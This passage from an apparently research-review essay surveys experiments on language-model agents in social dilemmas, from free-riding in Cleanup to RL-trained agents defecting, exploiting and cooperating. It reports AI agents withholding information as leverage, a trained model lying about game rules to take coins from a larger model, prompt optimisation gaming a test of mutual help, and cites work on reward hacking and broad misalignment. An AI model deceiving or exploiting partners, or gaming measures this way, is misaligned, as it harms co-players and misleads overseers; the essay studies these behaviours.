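To measure how widely each team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated the "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. If one agent does 60 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each, it is 2.5. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to make tools.

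A fall in the number of agents that clean can also mean an efficient division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also measured the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning at a high rate, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which is consistent with free-riding.

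The agents' notes show how some of them came to free-ride. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6-Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples "without firing or entering the river". Another agent on the same team had cleared 49 cells of waste, spent 114 steps at the river and eaten nothing. Both agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, but they drew different lessons because their experiences differed. One free-riding agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

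This lesson fails if the whole team adopts it. A GPT-6-Sol agent began the third trial of an episode with a plan to harvest while three teammates cleaned. At step 116 it noted that there were no apples in sight and that all four teammates were in the orchard, then set off for the river to look for waste. The selfish reinforcement learners that Willis and colleagues trained in Cleanup similarly cleaned only after the apples ran out.

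Lack of skill also contributed to this. The same GPT-6-Sol agent had cleared no waste in either of the first two trials because it had not found a tool that could. Leaving the river to teammates with working tools made sense for the team as well as for itself, at least while they kept cleaning. A GLM agent planned to clean in the third trial but cleared nothing. A low cleaning rate alone therefore does not show that an agent was exploiting its teammates.

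### How restraint broke down in the orchard

Every team in OpenHarvest ate the last apple before the trial ended. Apples left when the trial ends at step 400 are worth nothing, so even a well-run team might finish with an empty orchard, but most teams emptied theirs early. Claude's teams kept their orchards productive for much longer. In the table, the number of apples is the return divided by the average points per apple.

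| Model | Average return | Points per apple | Apples per agent | Picked at best ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 | 46% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 | 37% |
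| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 | 35% |

Claude's agents ate about 15 per cent more apples than GPT-6-Sol's and earned about 15 per cent more from each one. Restraint therefore accounts for at most about half of Claude's lead, and the rest comes from picking apples at the right time. By the last trial, the models had learned similar shares of the apple values, but most made less use of them than Claude did. Agents may pick too early to stop rivals from taking the apple first. However, Claude still picked apples at their best stage when it played with four other models, so timing seems to be at least partly a skill.

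Claude's agents showed less restraint as they gained experience. In the first trial of one episode, two of them ate every apple in a patch, and one of the two wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile, as in the note "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

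The rival agents were copies of Claude, though the prompt did not include this information. An agent that saw others strip a patch had less reason to hold back, and its own picking then gave the others less reason to hold back too. Hammond and colleagues describe this kind of cascade.

Claude's agents had worked out how to preserve the orchard and had done so for a time, but they gave up because of what the other agents did. This is the best evidence of defection in these experiments, because incompetence does not explain it well.

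### One cooperative model among four others

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams with one agent each from Claude, GPT-6-Sol, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude wrote in one of its notes that a teammate "never cleans" and assigned itself the last stage of the work. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of a single model, except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

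Guo and colleagues describe this as a cooperator giving up some of its return for the public good. But they measured the loss against the return in a team of five Claudes, which an agent in the mixed team could not choose to join. A selfish agent would compare its return with what it would get if it stopped cleaning. They did not make this comparison, and the results for GPT-6-Luna suggest that an agent can do worse by stopping when nobody else will clean. Claude may have been generous, or it may have lost a game of Chicken to co-players that were less willing to clean.

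In OpenHarvest, Claude gave up its restraint in the mixed team. The group emptied the orchard as quickly as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. "Apples held back mostly go to others", one of its agents wrote. Agents could fire a beam that sent the target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, but a Claude agent noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. In the earlier Harvest experiments with envious agents, a fine of 50 points made selfish agents hold back. The beam in OpenHarvest takes no points away, so it is a much weaker punishment.

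Claude therefore kept cooperating in the game where a lone cooperator can still gain, and stopped cooperating in the game where defection always gave a higher payoff. A self-interested agent might make the same choices, so it is risky to describe the model as generally cooperative, though the choices do not establish that Claude was following its own interest.

### Negotiating with strangers

Mixed teams also test how well a model deals with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested this. The contest used Concordia, a text simulation in which a program called the game master decides what happens when characters speak or act. Contestants designed agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners, as in the Melting Pot contest for reinforcement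 learners.

The scenarios came from five settings. In one, workers decide whether to join a strike that would raise everyone's wages but costs each striker a day's pay. In the other four, villages negotiate a defence against raiders, merchants haggle, contestants on a reality show play small matrix games, and friends try to agree on a pub. The unfamiliar characters were a majority in some tests and a minority in others.

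All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed only on the code and prompts around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" supplied as a baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

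The contest scores do not measure how often agents defected. Smith and colleagues found that common failures included selfish decisions, agents losing track of their goal, and a model sometimes producing no relevant output. The pub setting has no explicit conflict of interest, so failures there mainly reflect poor coordination. Several contestants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had overfitted their agents to those scenarios. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the contest is weak evidence about current models.

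### Failure when nobody gains by it

Removing the conflict of interest shows most clearly how much models fail for other reasons. Gallego's policy-writing experiments, first circulated as *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis*, do this for Cleanup. As in the Gathering experiment, the model writes one program for all ten players. The program has access to the whole map, and the model revises it three times using feedback on the results.

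The table gives the group's total reward per step. "Social feedback" means the model received scores for measures such as equality and sustainability as well as the average reward.

| Model | First program | Revised with reward only | Revised with social feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Each shot of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point in this version. Claude's first programs lost points on average, so the group would have done better by standing still, even though no player had a private interest.

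Gallego argues that social feedback helps because too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same low reward, so reward alone does not show which mistake a model has made. Low sustainability indicates too little cleaning, while low equality indicates too much, because the cleaners earn less reward than the other players. In one example, a program written with reward alone only ever let the same four players clean, whereas a program written with social feedback sent more players to the river as pollution rose.

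These programs show that models can solve much of the technical problem in Cleanup, given a full view and a few attempts, but not that selfish agents would cooperate. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a 2026 follow-up, calls cooperation under a single program "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". A company that controlled only one of the ten players could still gain by having that player skip the cleaning.

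Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict in a different way. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Over 20 rounds, an agent could request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept the information. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. The agents had instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

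A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting finished tasks. The figures are percentages of that total. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to locate the models' failures. When requests are automated, a shortfall comes mainly from agents that do not send what others need, whereas poor requesting or submission causes it when replies are automated.

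| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The model o3 could do the task almost perfectly when it received the information it requested, but copies of o3 often withheld information from one another. In its private reasoning, o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". About 39 per cent of its recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

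A social dilemma can't explain this, because withholding information brought the agent no reward. The most likely explanation is that o3 treated an exchange of information as a trade, in which giving something away weakens one's position. This approach might help in a market, but here it hurt every copy. Some failures to cooperate in real dilemmas may also come from such habits rather than from the payoffs.

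Withholding is harder to distinguish from incompetence in o3-mini. In normal play it answered about 95 per cent of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the system made all the requests automatically. It is not obvious why more frequent requests would make an unwilling agent do worse. The volume of automatic requests may have confused the model, in which case the test also measured competence.

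The title's claim about capability also rests on little evidence. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between general ability and output, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The stronger o3 did worse than o3-mini, but this one comparison doesn't show that stronger models usually do worse.

### Adapting without changing weights

The agents in OpenSocialJax adapted like independent learners. Each one saw its own score, changed its behaviour after good and bad trials, and could not see its co-players' reasoning. An agent that skipped the river and ate 39 apples recorded this as a success, much as a Q-learner would raise its estimate for the action, without noting that its success might lead its co-players to skip the river as well.

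The process still differs from reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner's update rule favours whatever earned reward, while a language model writes its own lessons, which need not depend on its score. The language model also starts with extensive knowledge about shared resources, and its behaviour had only five trials in which to change.

The notes are better evidence than an explanation that a model gives after its choice, because the model rereads them before later choices and they can influence what it does. However, Guo and colleagues published only a selection of them, and a note that predicts free-riding may still not cause it.

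Three episodes per game are very few for comparing models. The five agents in a team affect one another, so they are not five independent observations. The hidden rules also varied between episodes. In OpenHarvest, the gap between Claude and the other models is large, but the order of the lower-scoring models could easily change with more episodes.

Guo and colleagues used five agents in all their experiments with models, so they never tested one agent alone with the apples, which is how the original Harvest work separated defection from incompetence. If a lone GPT-6-Sol agent stripped its patches as quickly as a team does, the cause would be poor planning. If it left enough apples for the patches to regrow, its behaviour in a team would be much better evidence of defection.

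## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on their own payoff

A few research groups have now let language models play social dilemmas repeatedly while reinforcement learning makes the choices that earned points more likely. The tests of language models described earlier did not adjust a model's weights according to the points it won, so these experiments are the closest test of whether the results for small networks also hold for language models.

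### Three games for two players

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) report the broadest of these experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They froze each model's original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's responses. The same adapter played both sides of every ten-round game, and each side learned from its own points.

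One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. The prompt called the options A and B and never named the game, which made it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer. Selfish players could have sustained cooperation with these payoffs. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, cooperating for all ten rounds with a grim partner, who defects forever after the other player's first defection, earns about 19.5 points, while defecting throughout earns about 10.5.

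In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, both players know all the values, and they value at least one kind of item differently. Each player says how many of each item it wants. If the requests exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their requests. The pair earns most when each item goes to the player who values it more.

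Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Both send a message, then request a number of coins, and the same sharing rule applies. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors, so that the coins are worth more to Alice:

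| Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Coins to Alice, Bob | Points to Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 50, 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

If Alice asks for all ten coins, Bob gains 5 points by doing the same, which costs Alice 50. Bob could also lie by claiming to hold paper. If Alice is cooperative and believes him, she will leave him the coins, even though they are worth ten times as much to her as to him. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so two players who always leave the coins to the winner average 50 points each per round, while two who always ask for everything average 27.5.

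### Why playing a copy does not produce cooperation

The training method is a form of GRPO, which judges each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. Piche and colleagues start a group of K games from the same random seed, so that all of them have the same deals. For each round of each game they calculate the agent's advantage:

advantage = G − average of G in the other K − 1 games

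G is the discounted sum of the agent's own points from a given round to the end of the game. The "group" is a set of games. If four games give G values of 20, 24, 28 and 40, the advantage in the last game is 40 − 24 = 16, where 24 is the average of the other three. The update makes everything the agent wrote in that round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method never adds one player's points to the other's.

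A model that plays itself still learns to defect, even though it is on the receiving end of its own defections. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose the model cooperates half the time. The two sides choose separately, so whichever move one side makes, the other cooperates half the time. Cooperating then earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so the rewards from both sides push the shared adapter towards defection. This happens even though an adapter that always defects earns only 1 point against itself, while one that always cooperates earns 3.

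If the reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating averages 5.5 in the same situation and defecting averages 3.5, so the same method moves the adapter towards cooperation. The direction of training depends on whose points the reward includes, and sharing weights does not change that.

Language models in training choose their answers partly at random, so one copy regularly exploits the other, and training reinforces the exploitation. The Q-learners in the simplest proof by Bertrand and colleagues did not choose at random and never exploited each other.

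### The drift to greedy play

Every model that Piche and colleagues trained on its own payoff ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's payoff started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents truthfully told each other which hand they held but then asked for all ten coins.

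Piche and colleagues also trained agents on summed reward to obtain cooperators for Trust-and-Split. For Split No-Comm they wrote simple programs that always cooperate or always ask for everything. Their results give an empirical payoff matrix for each game, with points per player per round:

| Game | Two cooperators | Two greedy players | Greedy player against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy player |
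|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | about 128 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 49.9 | 27.5 | 50.6 | 17.5 |

All three games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the sizes of the greed and fear motives differ between them. In Trust-and-Split, fear is 10 points but greed is only 0.7, so exploiting a cooperator earns almost nothing extra. Selfish training still left the agents earning little more than half of what was available.

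The figure of 17.5 exaggerates the danger of cooperating. An agent that asks for all the coins when it has the winning hand, and none otherwise, would average at least 25 against any partner. The trained cooperators must sometimes have asked for too little when they had the winning hand, so part of the measured fear comes from their own poor play.

The fixed number of rounds probably does not explain the greed, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they made the number random. They also found that the trained agents became greedy even when half of their games were against earlier versions of themselves. These opponents were less varied than the random strategies with which Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation, because earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy are mostly stages in the same shift towards greed.

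Mutual defection also appears when the two learners do not share weights. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each on its own payoff. Each copy was given the rules and the last pair of moves and answered with a single letter, and its adapter was updated after every 20 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners averaged 1.00 per round, the payoff when both always defect.

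Results were less uniform in their other games. In Chicken, every pair settled on one player yielding and the other going straight, so the worst outcome for both did not last. In Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of pairs ended up hunting hare, the poorer equilibrium. The other 10 per cent reached the better one, which selfish learners had no reason to leave. Training on one's own payoff therefore led to mutual defection in every run only where both greed and fear favoured it, much as the slope formula for simple learners would suggest.

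### Partners that can and cannot punish

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning. Qwen did poorly for about 50 training steps, then its reward rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell. In some conversations, Qwen claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for the coins on that basis. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim because it used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not check whether the message was true. They saw the same pattern in a single run against GPT-5 nano.

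This result differs from mutual defection. GPT-OSS-120B was not learning across games and did not punish greed enough within them, so exploiting it was the best reply. The result shows that a smaller model can easily exploit a cooperative one after training against it. GPT-OSS-120B might have noticed the trick at a higher reasoning setting, and no competent player should fall for it.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a Gemma 2 model against a fixed tit-for-tat program, using the standard payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The model learned to defect even though tit-for-tat punishes defection. They describe this as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, although a patient player earns more by cooperating with it.

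The likely explanation is a short horizon. Tennant and colleagues trained with a software library at its default settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the tit-for-tat experiment, had to rewrite that library's algorithm for their own study because the standard version treats each answer as a complete episode. If the earlier training did the same, the model received credit only for the points from its current move, where defecting always earns one point more, whatever the partner does. The model would then have been learning a one-shot game, even though its prompt mentioned the previous round.

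The learners that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on 20-round games still defected on each other, so a longer horizon is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. But Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary selfish learner with a longer horizon against a frozen agent that retaliates, and it learned to cooperate. That learner used the same update and the same kind of reward that produced greed in self-play. The result refutes the claim that language models trained on their own payoff must defect, but it leaves open where retaliating partners come from.

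### Advantage Alignment, term by term

The retaliating agents came from a method called Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed for small networks. It is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA, but much cheaper. LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for a language model. Advantage Alignment only changes the number by which the update multiplies each round:

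credit for round t = A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the present round, which is all that ordinary training uses. A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage in the same round. The sum in brackets is the total of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, weighted towards recent rounds, so it is positive if the agent has been doing better than usual and negative if worse. The discount factor is γ, and β sets the strength of the whole added term.

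Suppose the agent defects, gaining an advantage of 1 and giving the co-player an advantage of −2. Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, with one earlier round. If the co-player exploited the agent in that round and left it with an advantage of −2, the credit is 1 + 0.9 × (−2) × (−1.8) = 4.24, and training strongly reinforces the defection. If the earlier round instead went well for the agent, with an advantage of +2, the credit is 1 − 3.24 = −2.24, so training discourages the same defection even though it earned more points.

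An agent trained this way tends to help a co-player after rounds that went well for the agent and hurt it after rounds that went badly. The derivation assumes that the co-player takes an action more often as that action becomes more valuable to it. The agent still aims for its own return, and it should get more helpful actions from the co-player by making them more rewarding for the co-player.

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B in eight training runs per game, with half of the games against earlier versions of the agent. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

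| Co-player of the Advantage Alignment agent | Agent earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Cooperator trained on summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents cooperated with each other much of the time and lost little to greedy players. They also exploited players who always cooperated, as expected of self-interested players. In Split No-Comm, a pair reached 86 per cent of the highest possible total.

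To check which parts of the training mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time, with three runs each. Without the additional term, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 1.0 instead of 2.96, and the agents in the other games became greedy too. Without earlier versions of themselves as partners, the agents in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. Without the comparison between games with the same hands, the agents in Trust-and-Split stopped improving, probably because luck in the hands hid the effect of their choices.

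Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games. To cooperate in those games, players must work out who should get what, and the instruction alone did not solve this harder problem.

### How fragile the remedy is

Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play in Trust-and-Split, and two did so in Split No-Comm, where a third fell below the best level. Piche and colleagues attribute the bad runs to a technical fault. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model began to assign different probabilities to the same answers. The updates then pushed the model in poor directions, and its language deteriorated.

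They also tried Olmo 3, a model from another family, on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's answers became malformed. Different settings might have prevented this, so the failure is better evidence of an engineering problem than of a flaw in the principle. But it means the evidence for cooperation comes from one model family, compared with three for greed.

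The strength β must also be tuned. The agents become greedy if it is too low, but if it is too high they can increase the added term by making their own results worse, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues used a different β for each game, choosing the lowest value that reliably kept the agents from becoming greedy.

A more basic obstacle is that training requires the co-player's advantages. A developer training both agents has them, but rival companies would have to share their agents' rewards. The trained agent no longer needs this information, so a company could train it in private and then release it among unfamiliar agents. Piche and colleagues tested only pairs, so how to retaliate in larger groups remains an open problem.

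### Shaping another language model's learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two learners an advantage over the other, and the results were less cooperative. In their method, ShapeLLM, the ordinary learner updates its weights after each 20-round episode. The advantaged learner, called the shaper, updates only after five episodes, and its prompt includes a running count of each outcome. The shaper's reward covers all five episodes, so it can learn to give up points early if that changes the co-player's behaviour later.

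In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its co-player 0.10. The co-player could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Although it learned only from its own payoff, it ended up cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the co-player cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it. By that stage the co-player may have almost stopped trying defection, and so had few chances to learn that defection would earn it more. Showing one learner a summary of past moves, without the slower updates, did not produce this effect.

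Training an independent learner on its own payoff therefore does not reliably make it cooperate or protect itself. Two such learners train each other to defect, but a partner that takes the learner's updates into account when planning can train it to follow other policies, including ones that are bad for the learner.

The same method led to cooperation in other conditions. In Stag Hunt, a selfish shaper and an ordinary learner hunted stag in every run and earned about 3.96 each, compared with 1.30 for two ordinary learners. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until mutual cooperation was its best outcome. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner, whose payoffs were unchanged, averaged 2.86.

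Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points did not work as well. When Garcia Segura and colleagues tried this, the shaper cooperated while the other player defected. Such exploitation removes only part of the pair's total, so a shaper rewarded for the total has less incentive to withhold cooperation.

These results come from one small model, with five or ten runs per condition, in games with two players and two options. The agents exchanged only single letters, so a pair that could argue or make promises might learn something different.

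### Rewarding something other than one's own points

Tennant and colleagues mainly wanted to teach cooperation by changing the reward. They compared the game's own payoffs with two rewards from moral philosophy. The "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' points. The "deontological" reward deducted 3 points for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and was otherwise zero.

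Both changes make cooperation the better immediate choice in the relevant situations. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating yields 6 if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects, while defecting yields 4 and 2. Agents trained on this reward cooperated with tit-for-tat, and those trained on the deontological reward almost never broke the rule. Agents trained on their own points together with the deduction also learned not to defect on a cooperator, though they cooperated only about half the time overall.

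Models first trained to be selfish for 500 episodes became more cooperative over another 500 with either moral reward. By the end of training they were still not quite as cooperative as models trained on moral rewards from the start, but in later tests the two groups played much alike. Selfish behaviour learned in one game is therefore not permanent, at least in a small model.

The trained models' behaviour also carried over to four other matrix games, in which the options had new names. But the utilitarian models kept cooperating in a game where defecting would have earned the pair more. They had apparently learned to choose the cooperative option rather than to maximise the total payoff. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two option names used in training, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that part of what they had learned was tied to the names. *MoralReason*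 (2025) makes the related criticism that the training and test games are too similar to prove that a moral principle generalised.

Supervised fine-tuning can also push a model towards selfish or moral play. The 2025 paper *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes calculating the best choices for a self-interested agent and for a morally motivated one, and training GPT-4o to imitate them. Because the model is copying a policy that the researchers worked out, its behaviour is not evidence of what a learner would discover from its payoffs.

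A shared reward removes the dilemma, but training can still reach a high score without much cooperation. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on a shared team reward in Cleanup, Harvest and Overcooked, a cooking game. Before training, a Qwen model in Cleanup fired the cleaning beam in 96 per cent of its moves and never turned to face the waste. Mao and Perrault therefore let the models choose from short behaviours, such as "clean dirt" at a given place, and left navigation to a planner. Each agent had its own adapter.

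The agents in Cleanup then divided into cleaners and apple-eaters. In one Overcooked kitchen, the reward rose because one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle. In Harvest, the apple patches survived much longer, although the reward hardly changed. Reward can therefore be a misleading measure of cooperation. Mao and Perrault know of no earlier work that trained language models to act step by step in such grid worlds. Their agents shared a reward, so we still lack the most direct comparison with the selfish learners in Cleanup and Harvest.

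*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives another case where the team's score is misleading. In its game, one of each agent's options is unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To do so, that other agent must pay a fee and give up a sure reward, and it can then post a warning. Malenfant trained some models to imitate scripted examples of this, and used reinforcement learning to reward well-formed reasoning and actions that matched a target. A third method, GEPA, rewrote a model's prompt to raise the team's score. None of these methods trained an agent on its own payoff, so the training results cannot show whether agents trained that way learn to neglect one another.

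Prompt rewriting raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which its agents paid to look up the danger fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. During the rewriting, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new prompt relied on that pattern, so the agents learned to succeed without helping each other, although the game was designed to measure help. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent and then to zero.

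### Whether selfish training spreads

A model that learns to defect in one game may also become more selfish in other tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. It learned to defect, which is unsurprising if the opponent keeps cooperating regardless. They then gave it three tests that were not used in training: the Dictator Game, in which a player divides a sum with someone who has no say; a choice between ways of allotting points to itself and another person; and a questionnaire on narcissism. The trained model gave consistently more selfish and individualistic answers than the original.

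This result is more worrying than the defection itself, because it suggests that training on payoffs in one setting could make a model less considerate in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a similar spread from narrow training to general behaviour in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They say that much about the causes of this spread remains unexplained.

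The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports contrary evidence from a model that learned to cheat on tasks through reinforcement learning. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, but it did not become generally malicious. The insecure-code models had learned by imitating examples, so how a model learns bad behaviour may affect how broadly that behaviour generalises.

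The tests that Jiao and colleagues used also closely resemble the training game, because two of them involve dividing something between oneself and another. A model that had learned only to prefer the larger number for itself would score as more selfish on both. This explanation fits the questionnaire results less well, but a model's answers about its own character are weak evidence of what it will do. A test in which selfishness takes an unfamiliar form, such as withholding help with a long task, would be more informative.

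### How far this carries to frontier models

Tennant and colleagues report that when companies use reinforcement learning to turn their models into assistants, the rewards tend to come from the preferences of human raters, or from written principles that people or other models apply. Garcia Segura and colleagues add that developers typically treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. A model trained this way does not gain by taking points from another learner, so its training doesn't contain the social dilemma that produced greedy behaviour in these experiments. Both descriptions date from 2025, and companies may have since started training more agents together.

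Piche and colleagues tested what happens when a finished model is trained further on its own score in a single dilemma. They did not compare models before and after ordinary post-training, so their experiments don't fully support their conclusion that "current post-training paradigms are not yet prepared" for real multi-agent settings.

The training was also unusually concentrated on the games. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Piche and colleagues set that penalty to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and very low in the other games, so the training did little to preserve the models' earlier cooperation. However, a penalty does not guarantee cooperation. Tennant and colleagues kept their software's default penalty, and the selfish model still defected. Mixing the game with thousands of other tasks, many of which reward helpfulness, might do more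 to preserve cooperation, but none of these experiments tried it.

Among the models of reported size that these groups trained by reinforcement learning on their own payoff in a dilemma, the largest had 8 billion parameters. Larger models might learn sooner that retaliation makes greed unprofitable, and so reciprocate earlier. Or they might become better at deceiving partners, as the 7-billion-parameter model did with GPT-OSS-120B. The models trained so far cover too narrow a range of sizes to show which is more likely.

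These results still give reason for caution about evidence from prompted models. All of the models in the Prisoner's Dilemma started with some tendency to cooperate, and all of them lost it in training. A company that saw its assistant cooperate in tests, and then trained it on the company's profits in a market full of similar agents, would have little reason to expect the cooperation to last.

Frontier models already differ in how selfishly they act before such training begins. Malenfant had five models, without further training, choose directly whether to give up some of their own reward to protect another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never did so when it would end up slightly worse off, and always did when it would end up slightly better off. Claude Opus 4.8 protected the other agent in 46 per cent of the cases where doing so was against its own interest, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 per cent, although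 both answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

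## Pricing algorithms and other deployed systems

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the game, the reward and the agents' partners. Systems already in use could provide evidence of how often social dilemmas arise between agents built by different companies, and how the agents then behave. The best-studied case is pricing software, where the evidence suggests cooperation rather than defection. Algorithms that each pursue one seller's profit can settle on high prices, which benefit the sellers at the buyers' expense.

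### Price competition as a social dilemma

Much of this research uses the same model of a market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and in every period both choose a price at the same moment. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. If the firms meet only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The formula gives these profits, with firm 1's first:

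| | Firm 2 charges 1.92 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

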